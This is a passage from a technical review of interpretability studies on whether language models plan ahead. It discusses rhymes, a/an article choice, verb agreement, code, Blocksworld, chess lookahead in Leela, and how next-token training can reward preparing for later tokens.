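Patching doesn't show whether Gemma 3 27B uses the newline when nobody has altered it. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline might matter only when a researcher inserts something there. Some evidence comes from Maar and colleagues, who blocked the model's attention to the last word, the newline or both. Blocking both badly damaged its rhyming. With only one blocked, the model still planned well by their measures, but its lines led up to the rhyme best when it could attend to both. The newline therefore helps even without steering, but it isn't the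 only store, since the model can rely on either position when the other is blocked.

A model could also copy the sound to the newline but not use it until the end of the line. This would still be improvising, except that the model would retrieve the sound from the newline instead of from "fright". Ma and Rui's patching can't exclude this, because it measures only the final rhyme. Steering at the newline is more informative. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, it produced lines that led to the new rhyme about as well as lines produced by steering at the last word, even when the model regenerated the ending without the first line in its context. The steering vectors were averages over many lines, however, so they could have introduced suitable subject matter as well as a sound.

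Combining the two methods would remove much of this doubt. Researchers could patch the newline using pairs such as "fright" and "fear", let Gemma 3 27B write the whole second line, then remove the first line and have the model refill the last word. If the refilled word still tended to rhyme with "fear", that would suggest that the copied sound, rather than the subject matter, had shaped the words leading up to the rhyme.

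## Does a model choose "a" or "an" with the noun already in mind?

Backward planning is hard to measure in couplets because many different words could lead up to "light". English articles provide a simpler test. A model about to write "an accountant" has to prepare only one word, either "a" or "an", and the sound of the next word determines which is correct. When the next word is the noun, the model needs some information about that noun to choose the article reliably.

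### Why predicting the article requires an estimate of the noun

Suppose a model has read "Someone who handles financial records is" and will continue with an article and one of four nouns. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Noun | Before the article | After "an" | After "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 45% | 75% | 0% |
| auditor | 15% | 25% | 0% |
| bookkeeper | 30% | 0% | 75% |
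| treasurer | 10% | 0% | 25% |

The probability of "an" is the combined probability of the nouns that begin with a vowel sound:

P(an) = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60

That leaves 0.40 for "a". Once the model writes "an", "bookkeeper" and "treasurer" drop out, and the other two nouns share the whole probability between them:

P(accountant | an) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Next-token training rewards a model for giving "an" the right probability, and that probability depends here on how likely each noun is to follow. An accurate model must therefore extract some of the information that determines the noun before it writes the article.

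The model could choose "an" without representing the word "accountant". It could learn that descriptions of financial work tend to come before "an", and work out the noun afterwards.

The most likely noun doesn't always determine the article either. If "auditor" had a probability of 0% and "treasurer" had 25%, "accountant" would still be the most likely noun at 45%, but "a" would have a 55% probability. A model that always picks its most probable token would then write "a" followed by "bookkeeper". Experiments therefore have to show that the model represents a particular noun and that this representation affects the article.

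### A neuron for "an" in GPT-2

*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023), which began as a hackathon entry, was an early attempt to find out how a model chooses its articles. Miller and Neo had trouble finding any prompt for which GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gave "an" as its top prediction, so they switched from the smallest version to GPT-2 Large. Given the prompt "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", GPT-2 Large assigned "an" a probability of 64%.

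When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model predicted "a". They then patched activations from the apple run into the lemon run, one neuron at a time, in the feed-forward network of layer 31. Patching neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the original difference between the scores for "an" and "a". Patching the entire network restored 49%.

The neuron's output closely matches the model's vector for the token "an", so activating the neuron makes that token more likely. In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" was the top prediction more often when the neuron was more active.

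The post doesn't show that GPT-2 plans. The neuron promotes the article, but Miller and Neo didn't establish what activates it. Their patching results suggest that information about "apple" reaches the position of "picked" in layer 26, five layers before the neuron, but they didn't trace a path from there to the neuron. They say they don't have a full answer to how the model knows which article to use.

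They also measured only the article, so they couldn't tell whether the same information later produced "apple". The prompt already contains that word, so the model could have copied it from there. A planning model would need some component that promotes "an", but so would a model that had only learned to write "an" after a mention of an apple tree.

In the same sample, "an" was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times, although it occurred 12,000 times. Miller and Neo suggest that smaller models may fall back on "a" because it is more common. But even a perfect predictor would choose "an" less often than it occurs. When the text doesn't determine the noun, most candidates begin with a consonant, so "a" is the better guess even when "an" comes next.

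### The accountant features in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a representation of the noun causes the choice of article in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 requiring "a" and 105 requiring "an". They preceded each description with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", so that the model would predict an article.

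A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time on this dataset, so the researchers reported recall for each article separately. Recall is the share of cases requiring an article in which the model predicted it. Recall of "a" was above 80% in every model, but the two smallest models always predicted "a". Recall of "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and exceeded 80% at 14 billion. The base versions did slightly better on "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, so this ability doesn't depend on instruction tuning.

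The smaller models could have failed because they couldn't predict the noun. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article and let each model continue. Models with more than four billion parameters produced the intended noun over 80% of the time, and smaller ones had moderate success. These figures overstate how well the models could have predicted the noun before the article appeared, since "an" itself narrows the choice. With the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases.

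The researchers then made an attribution graph for each example. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the model had written the article. These features activated others that promote "accountant" as an output, which then activated features that promote "an". The accountant features seem to be ordinary features for the word, like the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

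To test many examples, Hanna and Ameisen selected noun features automatically. Each feature had to be active at "is" and either promote the expected noun (or the start of it) or respond most strongly to texts that often contained the noun. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by 5 where it had chosen the wrong one.

Removing the features made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct, and boosting them made "an" much more likely where the models had missed it. Neither change had much effect on examples that called for "a". As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen features. Removing these occasionally did some harm, but boosting them didn't improve the models' choices.

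Setting a feature to zero is a much milder change than setting it to −10 times its normal activity, as the Haiku study did. The harm from zeroing is therefore good evidence that the models use these features in ordinary runs.

The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have a working connection from the noun to the article but don't always activate it strongly enough. These two models also had notably fewer active noun features when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right, which supports this explanation. The two smallest models seldom had any active noun features, while the largest had many whether it got "an" right or wrong.

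### Why the effects fall almost entirely on "an"

"A" is far more common than "an" in English, so a model with no information about the noun should predict "a". If researchers remove the features for "biologist" or "accountant", the model loses its information about the noun and writes "a" in both cases, which is wrong only for "accountant". Boosting works the same way, because the model needs evidence from the noun to predict "an".

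The attribution graphs show a similar difference. Hanna and Ameisen calculated how much of the influence on the output passed through the noun features. This share was larger when a model correctly predicted "an" than when it failed to. For "a", the difference was smaller and reversed. The share was never large, probably because much of the influence comes from features that detect that an article is due and promote both "a" and "an".

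Writing "a biologist" correctly is therefore little evidence of planning. Only the "an" examples, about a quarter of the dataset, can provide much evidence.

### Does the noun feature promote "an" directly?

The accountant feature might make "an" more likely by accident. Every feature adds a vector to the hidden state, and the vector for "accountant" might point partly in the direction that raises the output probability of "an". This wouldn't be surprising, because the two words often occur together. If another part of the model promoted articles in general, this small effect could be enough to make the model choose "an" over "a", even if it had no mechanism for matching the article to a planned noun.

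Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding the model's other features at their original values. The noun features could then affect the output directly but couldn't activate the features that promote "an". Removing the noun features now did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect in the original tests must therefore have passed through other features, as the graphs suggested.

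In another test, Hanna and Ameisen boosted noun features from the article task while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. The researchers take this as further evidence that the noun features don't promote articles directly. It also suggests a limit on the planning they found, since a representation of "accountant" doesn't always lead a model to write an article first, and the prompt apparently has to make an article likely too.

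The story test also adds to the evidence for forward planning, which by definition requires the same representation to cause both the article and the noun. The main experiments measured only changes in the article's probability. The stories show that these features can make a model write the noun, but in a different setting from the one where they affected the article. A stricter test would remove the accountant features at "is", supply "an", and measure whether the model became less likely to write "accountant".

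### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word spread over several tokens. Writing "an" would then take no more planning than writing the first piece of "Colosseum". Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also make a verb agree with a number they haven't written yet, as in "there is 1 dog", where the words are much less likely to form a single unit.

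They tested this with 360 short subtraction problems, such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", which the models had to repeat and complete. All the models did well when the correct next word was "are". When it was "is", the two smallest models failed and the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, but those with 8 billion parameters or more were always right.

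When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number almost every time, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". This rules out the possibility that they failed simply because they couldn't subtract. It doesn't show that they had worked out the number before the verb, since they could have done the subtraction afterwards. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead tended to write "1" after a wrong "is", changing the answer to agree with the verb.

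The graphs contained features for the number 1 that activated features promoting "is". Removing the number features generally lowered the probability of the correct verb, and boosting them raised it, but again only in the "is" examples. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for articles, because the "is" examples had the most number features to change and were the only ones the models got wrong. Features for larger numbers were rarer, perhaps because the transcoders did not capture them. When the researchers held the other features fixed, the effects were again weaker, though the number features' direct effect on the output explains somewhat more of the result here than it did for articles.

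The verb results show that models can prepare for a later word without having memorized a familiar phrase, but they don't rule out that "an accountant" is a memorized phrase. Invented words test this more directly, because a model can't have memorized a phrase containing a word it has never seen. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, created such words inside three models with one to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

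The researchers first checked whether the models' token embeddings encode whether a word starts with a vowel sound. For each model, they trained a linear classifier on about 9,000 tokens whose first letter matches their opening sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The classifiers got all 41 exceptions right in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma, which shows that they had learned the sound and not just the first letter. When the researchers removed the direction each classifier used, a second classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation on the ordinary words.

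They then made 500 artificial embeddings for each model, with a distribution like that of real words. From each embedding *z*, they removed the part that lay along the vowel direction *d* and put back a chosen amount:

*z*(*α*) = *z* − (*z* · *d*)*d* + *αd*

A low *α* gives the invented word the value typical of words that begin with a consonant sound, and a high *α* gives it the value typical of words that begin with a vowel sound. Everything else about the word stays the same.

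The researchers put the invented word in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a [word]" and asked the models to translate it into English. The Chinese sentence gives no clue about which English article to use. After "I saw", all three models preferred "a" when *α* was low and "an" when it was high, although the preference for "an" was weaker.

The models must therefore have chosen the article using the sound of the upcoming word, not a stored phrase. This is strong evidence against the single-unit explanation, at least as a general account of how models choose articles. It is weaker evidence of planning, because the prompt supplied the invented word and the models only had to anticipate where they would use it.

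Kim and Lee also adapted the Future Lens method of reading later tokens from a hidden state. They report that small models about to write the article forecast the token after it and use that token's sound to choose between "a" and "an". The Qwen-3 models of similar size failed to write "an" in the financial-records task, but they had to work out the noun from a description there, not translate one they had been given.

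### Agreement in Spanish and Chinese

Spanish articles depend on the noun's gender. Given a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles, a model should write "el" before "pulpo" (octopus), which is masculine. Hanna and Ameisen tested models on 411 descriptions, 223 of which called for "el" and 188 for "la". Recall of "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 60%. Changing the noun features had little effect, mainly because few of them were active.

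The features that were active often represented the English word. "Octopus" has no gender in English, so an English feature alone would not indicate which Spanish article to use. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may not be capable enough in languages other than English and Chinese. The failure is therefore limited evidence about planning in Spanish, and a model with stronger Spanish might do better.

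Chinese has another kind of agreement. A number and a noun need a measure word between them, rather like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that called for different measure words. They suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and added those for another's, to see whether the measure word would change to match. The success rate rose with model size, from 20% to 52%.

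With the other features held fixed, the effects were still about half as large. Direct promotion therefore explains more for Chinese measure words than for "a" and "an". This makes sense because some Chinese measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, whereas "an" shares no meaning with "accountant". Ten sentences are also too few to say much about Chinese in general.

### Changing the answer to a question

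Maar and colleagues tested the choice between "a" and "an" in the same 23 models they had used for rhymes. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that strongly suggested one noun or the other. The paper counts its ten pairs as 20 because each was steered in both directions. Each question came after two sample answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane".

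The researchers used 13 questions per noun to calculate the steering vector, the average difference in hidden states between questions about the two nouns in a pair. They tested it on another five questions per noun and on seven neutral questions per pair that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?". They tried steering at the question mark and at the tokens just before and after it, then reported the best position and layer. The best position was usually the last word of the question, although the question mark worked best for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions.

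Steering made the target noun more common in the answers, and in all 23 models the articles shifted to match. For example, steering from a noun like "elephant" to one like "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common. The intervention came several tokens before the article, since the prompt continued with a new line and "Answer:". On the suggestive questions, the target noun was still far less common with steering than when the question called for it. Steering worked considerably better on neutral questions, especially in instruction-tuned models.

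The shift in all 23 models is compatible with the failure of the smallest Qwen-3 models to write "an", because the two studies measured different things. A model's probability of "an" can rise from 5% to 20%, which is a shift in the right direction, without "an" becoming its top prediction. Maar and colleagues also kept only questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly, and their sample answers included both articles.

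Their results show that the article depends on information about the answer, but not that the model had chosen the answer by the end of the question. A vector calculated from questions about elephants and whales also carries the subject of those questions, so steering may make the model treat a question about an elephant as one about a whale. The model might then choose the noun only when it reaches "Answer:". It would still choose the noun before writing the article, but it would be planning less far ahead.

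Steering might also change the article first, which would then change the noun. Maar and colleagues checked for this with "is" and "are" in Gemma 3 27B, using questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer was always 1 or 3. They steered at the question mark, and the model had to continue after "Now there".

For the question about the keys, steering towards 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The change of verb therefore can't explain the change of number, which suggests that the vector affected a representation of the answer that the model used to choose both the verb and the number.

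The keys question was unusually responsive. On average, steering from 3 to 1 produced "is" in only 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. There were ten test questions for each answer, so if the keys question was one of them, it accounts for nearly all of the average effect on the verb. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3. In that direction, the vector seems to have signaled a plural answer without changing the answer.

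## How far ahead do models look outside poetry?

An article usually comes one token before its noun, so choosing between "a" and "an" takes little lookahead. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyme comes an average of eight tokens after the newline. Comparing these with other kinds of text involves two distances: how far before a word the model represents it, and how far before the word the text starts leading up to it. A model could represent a word twenty tokens early and still use that representation only to choose the article before it.

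Maar and colleagues ran an "is" or "are" test on Gemma 3 27B, steering the model at the question mark, about seven tokens before the number. But the only word that had to agree with the number was the verb directly before it. Without steering, the model chose the right verb and the right number at least 97% of the time. Steering seldom changed the number, so a single vector at the question mark captured little of what normally determines the answer.

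### Steering stories towards a word

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether features like the one for "night" in Qwen-3's couplets, which they call "say X" features, would make a model prepare for a word in ordinary prose. They used 100 openings of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. For each model, they took the ten words with the most "say X" features and set those features to 3, 5 or 7 times their original activity while the model continued the stories.

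They then checked whether each continuation contained the word, whether it was coherent up to that point, and whether the words before it had changed to suit it. A program did the first check. A Claude model did the second, and agreed with human judgements on 80% of a sample of 100. In most of its errors, it marked incoherent text as coherent. For each model tested, the researchers did the third check by hand on 100 outputs that had passed the first two.

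In a story about a girl going for a walk, the model's usual continuation was "She saw a cat and started to follow it", but with the "night" feature raised it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models wrote the chosen word more often, and when they did so coherently, they were more likely to build a phrase around it. Even in the best model, Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of outputs passed all three checks.

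The results depended heavily on steering strength. When the steering was too strong, the model wrote the word where it didn't fit, or wrote only that word. Some features rarely produced their word. The 10% is an average over the three strengths, so the best strength for a given feature might do better.

These phrases start only one or two tokens before the chosen word. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features work by promoting common phrases that end in the word, though they are quite uncertain about this. That would still be backward planning under their definition, but over a very short distance. Because the researchers supplied the word, the experiment doesn't show how often the models plan when they write stories without interference.

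### Planning in computer code

Code is a promising place to look for longer plans, because an early choice in a program can require something much later. Nainani and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on short Python exercises that come with tests to check the answer. They used the first 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version solved.

For a given token in a solution, the researchers found the features most responsible for the model's prediction and looked for any that also promote a later token. They suppressed those features and had the model write the rest of the solution again. They counted it as planning if the later token disappeared and the tokens leading up to it changed. By this standard, the model planned in 13 exercises and improvised in 11. The other 36 received neither label.

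The paper describes three of the planning cases in detail. In the first, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second value in each pair. It wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 selects the second value because Python counts from zero. Features promoting "1" helped cause the comma after "marks", eight tokens before the 1. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

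This looks like preparation, because the comma is needed only if something follows it. But closing the bracket also ended the function, which removed "key" and "lambda" along with the 1. Any intervention that made the model stop early would have met the condition that the later token disappears. The model may have been preparing to specify a sorting rule without having selected the 1.

In the second case, the task was to arrange digits into the largest possible number. The model began with `digits.sort()`. Just before it wrote "digits", there were active features promoting "sort", which comes two tokens after "digits". When these features were suppressed, the model wrote a program that finds the largest single digit. This is better evidence of planning because the model switched to a different, coherent approach instead of stopping, but the lookahead is much shorter.

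The third case seems to involve the longest plan. The model had to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers). It used the correct formula, *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Suppressing features for "2" at the formula's opening bracket, a dozen or more tokens before the 2, made the model write an incorrect recursive formula instead. Nainani and colleagues traced the earliest of these features to the word "find" in the instructions, 162 tokens before the bracket.

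The feature at "find" can't be the start of a plan for this formula. The instructions read "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and at "find" the model had not yet read what to find. Its hidden state there would have been the same whatever function the instructions went on to request. The distance from the bracket to the 2 is a more reasonable estimate of how far ahead the model was planning.

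The researchers also tried a range of suppression strengths, which gave each case several chances to meet the conditions. Suppressing unrelated features at the same strengths would show how many of the 13 cases to expect by chance.

The same model improvised when given the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the last word. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when the model planned and when it improvised.

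They also tested the base version of the model on the 24 exercises that had received a label. The instruction-tuned version had improvised on 11 of these and planned on 13. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The planning exercises may be harder, but the base model's mistakes suggest that it was often planning badly. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote a wrong formula containing the minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose the right target but doesn't create the ability to plan.

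### Moving blocks

Before most of this work, researchers had looked for evidence of lookahead in tasks with explicit steps. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) used Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which the solver moves stacked coloured blocks one at a time to reach a given arrangement. They trained two open seven-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, to fill in the colours in a written plan of up to six steps. Picking up a block and putting it down counted as separate steps. On the longest six-block problems, the models completed 61% and 63% of the plans correctly, and the researchers analysed 400 of the correct ones.

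At the first step, a probe on Llama-2 could predict the colour in the sixth step with 51% accuracy, and its accuracy rose as the sixth step came closer. But the prompt states the final arrangement, so the probe may be able to predict a likely last move from that, even if the model hasn't computed one.

Men and colleagues therefore added an intervention. They blocked the model's attention to the colours in all the steps already written, then restored it for a single step and measured the change in the probability of the right colour. Restoring only the second step raised that probability by 0.24 for the sixth step. For the fifth step, restoring the third helped most, raising the probability by 0.46. The researchers argue that a model computing only its next action would store nothing in one step that could help with a later one, so they take these gains as causal proof of lookahead.

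Hiding part of the written record shows that the model uses its earlier moves, but this isn't evidence of lookahead, because a model that chooses one move at a time also needs a record of which blocks have already moved. To test for lookahead, researchers could change a later step in the model's hidden states before it writes any of the plan, then see whether the earlier steps adjust.

### Looking ahead in chess

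The most detailed evidence of a multi-step plan comes from a chess network rather than a language model. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but the researchers used only the network, which takes a board and computes a probability for every legal move in a single pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as one position in its input sequence.

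In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then delivers checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land two half-moves later. (A half-move is one player's turn.)

The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly so that the original move was no longer best, then copied one square's hidden state from the model's run on the altered board into its run on the original. In layer 10, patching the square where the third half-move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move would land.

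The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight linking those squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads attend along the lines on which a knight, bishop or rook can move. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from reading the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles used for this test. The network therefore seems to consider what the piece could do after it reaches that square.

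Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer puzzles. Patching the square of the fifth half-move affected the first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly. The seventh half-move seemed close to the network's limit. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines of play. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if the network compared the two lines. Cruz acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching could also produce these results.

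Neither study shows that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, because these were the most likely to require lookahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) is about cases where, in the words of its full title, "learned priors override look-ahead" in a chess network. It suggests that representing a good continuation doesn't guarantee that the network will play it.

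Leela's developers trained this network to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine. It learned to choose one move at a time, but the best move often depended on later ones, and the network came to represent some of those internally. This is good evidence that training can produce lookahead that nobody programmed in.

The chess result is much weaker evidence about language models. Leela takes in the whole board at once, and information can pass between squares in both directions. Its network already has a position for the square where a rook will land, while a language model has no position yet for a word it hasn't written. Looking ahead also helps more consistently in chess than in most text. Jenner and colleagues say that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

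### One target, several candidates or a sequence of steps?

The table gives the distances that the interventions support. For chess, it counts half-moves after the one the network is choosing.

| Case | Distance | What the model seems to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, Qwen-3 | 1 or 2 tokens | One word, supplied by the researchers |
| "Is" or "are", Gemma 3 27B | About 7 tokens from the steering to the number, 1 from the verb | One number |
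| Sorting pairs, Gemma-2-2B | 8 tokens | One token, or the sorting rule it belongs to |
| Largest number, Gemma-2-2B | 2 tokens | One operation |
| Tetrahedral numbers, Gemma-2-2B | 12 or more tokens | One token, with a competing one in the base model |
| Blocksworld, Llama-2 and Vicuna | None established | Unclear |
| Chess, Leela | 2 half-moves, and 4 in many longer puzzles | A line of moves, sometimes two |

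In language models, most of the evidence is for planning toward a single target, partly because the methods usually test one later token at a time. Two cases show more than one candidate. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" available at the newline, and the base version of Gemma-2-2B had both "2" and the minus sign. These were alternative ways to continue, not successive steps in one plan.

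To show that a model holds a sequence, researchers would need to find at least two later steps in its hidden states and show that one depends on the other. None of the language-model experiments does this. When Gemma-2-2B wrote the comma in the sorting program, it might have represented "key", "lambda" and "1" separately, or represented only "1" and worked out the rest as it wrote.

Leela comes closer, because information about the third half-move affects its choice of the first. Probes could also find information about the opponent's reply, but patching the square of that reply had little direct effect when it differed from the squares of the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply was usually obvious, or that removing the opponent's best answer didn't make the first move look any worse.

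## Why would training on the next word produce lookahead?

Leela's developers trained it to choose one move at a time, but it also learned to represent later moves. Lookahead in language models is puzzling for the same reason. In next-token training, a model reads existing text and, at every position, gives a probability to each token that could come next. Its score at that position depends only on the probability it gave the actual next token. At the newline in the middle of a couplet, the score therefore rewards only computation that helps predict the first word of the second line, not computation that prepares for the rhyme.

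In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain why this doesn't follow and try to measure how much models prepare for later tokens. Their models were small by current standards, but more recent studies still use their definitions.

### How a later prediction changes an earlier computation

The error at one position, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Training adds up the losses at all positions in a text and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the total would change as each of the model's weights increased. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the total.

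Attention lets each position read hidden states from earlier positions, so the loss at one position also depends on computations at earlier ones. To show this, Wu and colleagues treat the model as if it had a separate copy of its weights at every position. Let *θ*(*i*) be the copy at position *i* and *ℓ*(*j*) the loss at position *j*. All the copies contain the same numbers, so the gradient for the shared weights *θ* is a double sum:

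d*ℓ*/d*θ* = Σ Σ ∂*ℓ*(*j*)/∂*θ*(*i*), summed over *i* = 1 to *n* and *j* = *i* to *n*

The second sum starts at *i* because a computation can't affect predictions at earlier positions.

Take the text "New York City". The model makes two predictions, "York" at position 1 and "City" at position 2, and the double sum has three terms:

d*ℓ*/d*θ* = ∂*ℓ*(1)/∂*θ*(1) + ∂*ℓ*(2)/∂*θ*(2) + ∂*ℓ*(2)/∂*θ*(1)

- ∂*ℓ*(1)/∂*θ*(1) is the effect of the computation at "New" on the prediction of "York".
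- ∂*ℓ*(2)/∂*θ*(2) is the effect of the computation at "York" on the prediction of "City".
- ∂*ℓ*(2)/∂*θ*(1) is the effect of the computation at "New" on the prediction of "City", by way of the hidden states that position 2 reads.

The last of these is a cross-position term. If storing information at "New" makes "City" easier to predict, this term pushes the weights towards storing it, even if it doesn't help predict "York". Next-token training therefore doesn't optimise each prediction in isolation.

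A text with 64 predictions has 64 terms that link a position to its own loss and 2,016 cross-position terms. The cross-position terms are more numerous but not necessarily more important. When Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient during the training of Pythia-410M, an open model, the part from each position's own prediction was consistently larger.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

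The double sum shows that preparation can arise, but not that it does. Wu and colleagues introduced the distinction between pre-caching, which helps only with later tokens, and breadcrumbs, which help with the next token and happen to help with later ones too. With breadcrumbs, a model might represent "dog" to predict "barked", and later positions could then read the same representation.

To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they train a model with the cross-position terms removed, which they call myopic training. The model can still read earlier hidden states, but later losses no longer affect how it learns to compute those states. Training therefore doesn't reward pre-caching, and later predictions can only benefit from breadcrumbs.

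They define the *myopia gap* as the difference between the lowest total loss a myopic model can reach and the lowest any model of the same design can reach. The *local myopia bonus* is how much a particular model's predictions would improve if it kept its existing hidden states at earlier positions but could devote its current computation entirely to the next token.

A small example with invented losses shows how they differ. Suppose position 1 stores a single number *a*, which affects both predictions:

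*ℓ*(1) = (*a* − 1)² and *ℓ*(2) = (*a* − 3)²

Ordinary training minimises the sum, which gives *a* = 2, a loss of 1 at each position and a total of 2. Myopic training sets *a* using only *ℓ*(1), which gives *a* = 1. The losses are then 0 and 4, so the myopia gap is 4 − 2 = 2. The local bonus is the drop in loss at position 1 when it uses 1 for its own prediction while position 2 still reads the stored value of 2. That loss falls from 1 to 0, so the bonus is 1.

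Now suppose position 1 has room for two numbers, one for each prediction. Ordinary training can store 1 in the first and 3 in the second, and both losses fall to zero. The local bonus is also zero, because preparing for position 2 no longer makes the prediction at position 1 worse. Myopic training would leave the second number at its starting value, so the later prediction could be much worse. A small local bonus can therefore mean either that a model doesn't prepare or that it prepares with little harm to its current prediction.

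In practice, researchers can only estimate these quantities by comparing training runs. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to a myopic solution, but their proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which isn't true for large neural networks.

### Tasks that require preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task that strongly favours preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number *x* and a switch *z* that is either 0 or 1. It must output

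*y*(*n*) = *z*(*n*) × [sin 10*x*(*n* − 1) + … + sin 10*x*(*n* − 10)] + (1 − *z*(*n*)) × *x*(*n*)

When the switch is off, the model only has to repeat the current number. When it is on, the model has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sine of each result, and add up the sines. A model can prepare for this by computing one sine at every position, even though that sine is useless there, and adding the stored values when the switch comes on. Otherwise, it has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once.

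The researchers trained two-layer transformers with the switch on between 1% and 100% of the time. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, little or no better than always answering zero.

Probes showed that the ordinary models computed sines before they were needed. After the first layer, a linear probe could read the sine for the current number but not those for earlier numbers, which became readable after the second layer. The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because *x* and sin 10*x* have almost no linear relationship. The model learned to compute the sine even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which leaves about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need it. Training can therefore produce preparation that is seldom used, at least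 when it takes few of the model's resources.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers. On problems with one four-digit and one eight-digit number, the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic model 26%. The digits in the problem are random, so no computation would help a model predict the next one. Only the cross-position terms train it to start computing the answer while it reads the problem.

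Padding the numbers with extra zeros made this clearer. The ordinary model's accuracy rose to 99% on five-digit by five-digit problems, which suggests that it used the extra positions for computation. The myopic model's accuracy on the same problems fell from 39% to 5%. Its training did not encourage it to use the zeros for anything except predicting more zeros, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer input also made it harder for the model to attend to the right digits.

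### How much preparation does ordinary text require?

In both tasks, the information needed for later predictions was of little or no use for the next one. Ordinary text is different: the subject of a sentence, for instance, helps predict many of the words that follow. To measure the myopia gap on text, Wu and colleagues trained four versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens.

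| Version | What it reads from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own hidden states, shaped by present and later losses | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Its own hidden states, shaped only by present losses | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | Hidden states from the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to the past | Nothing | 5.33 |

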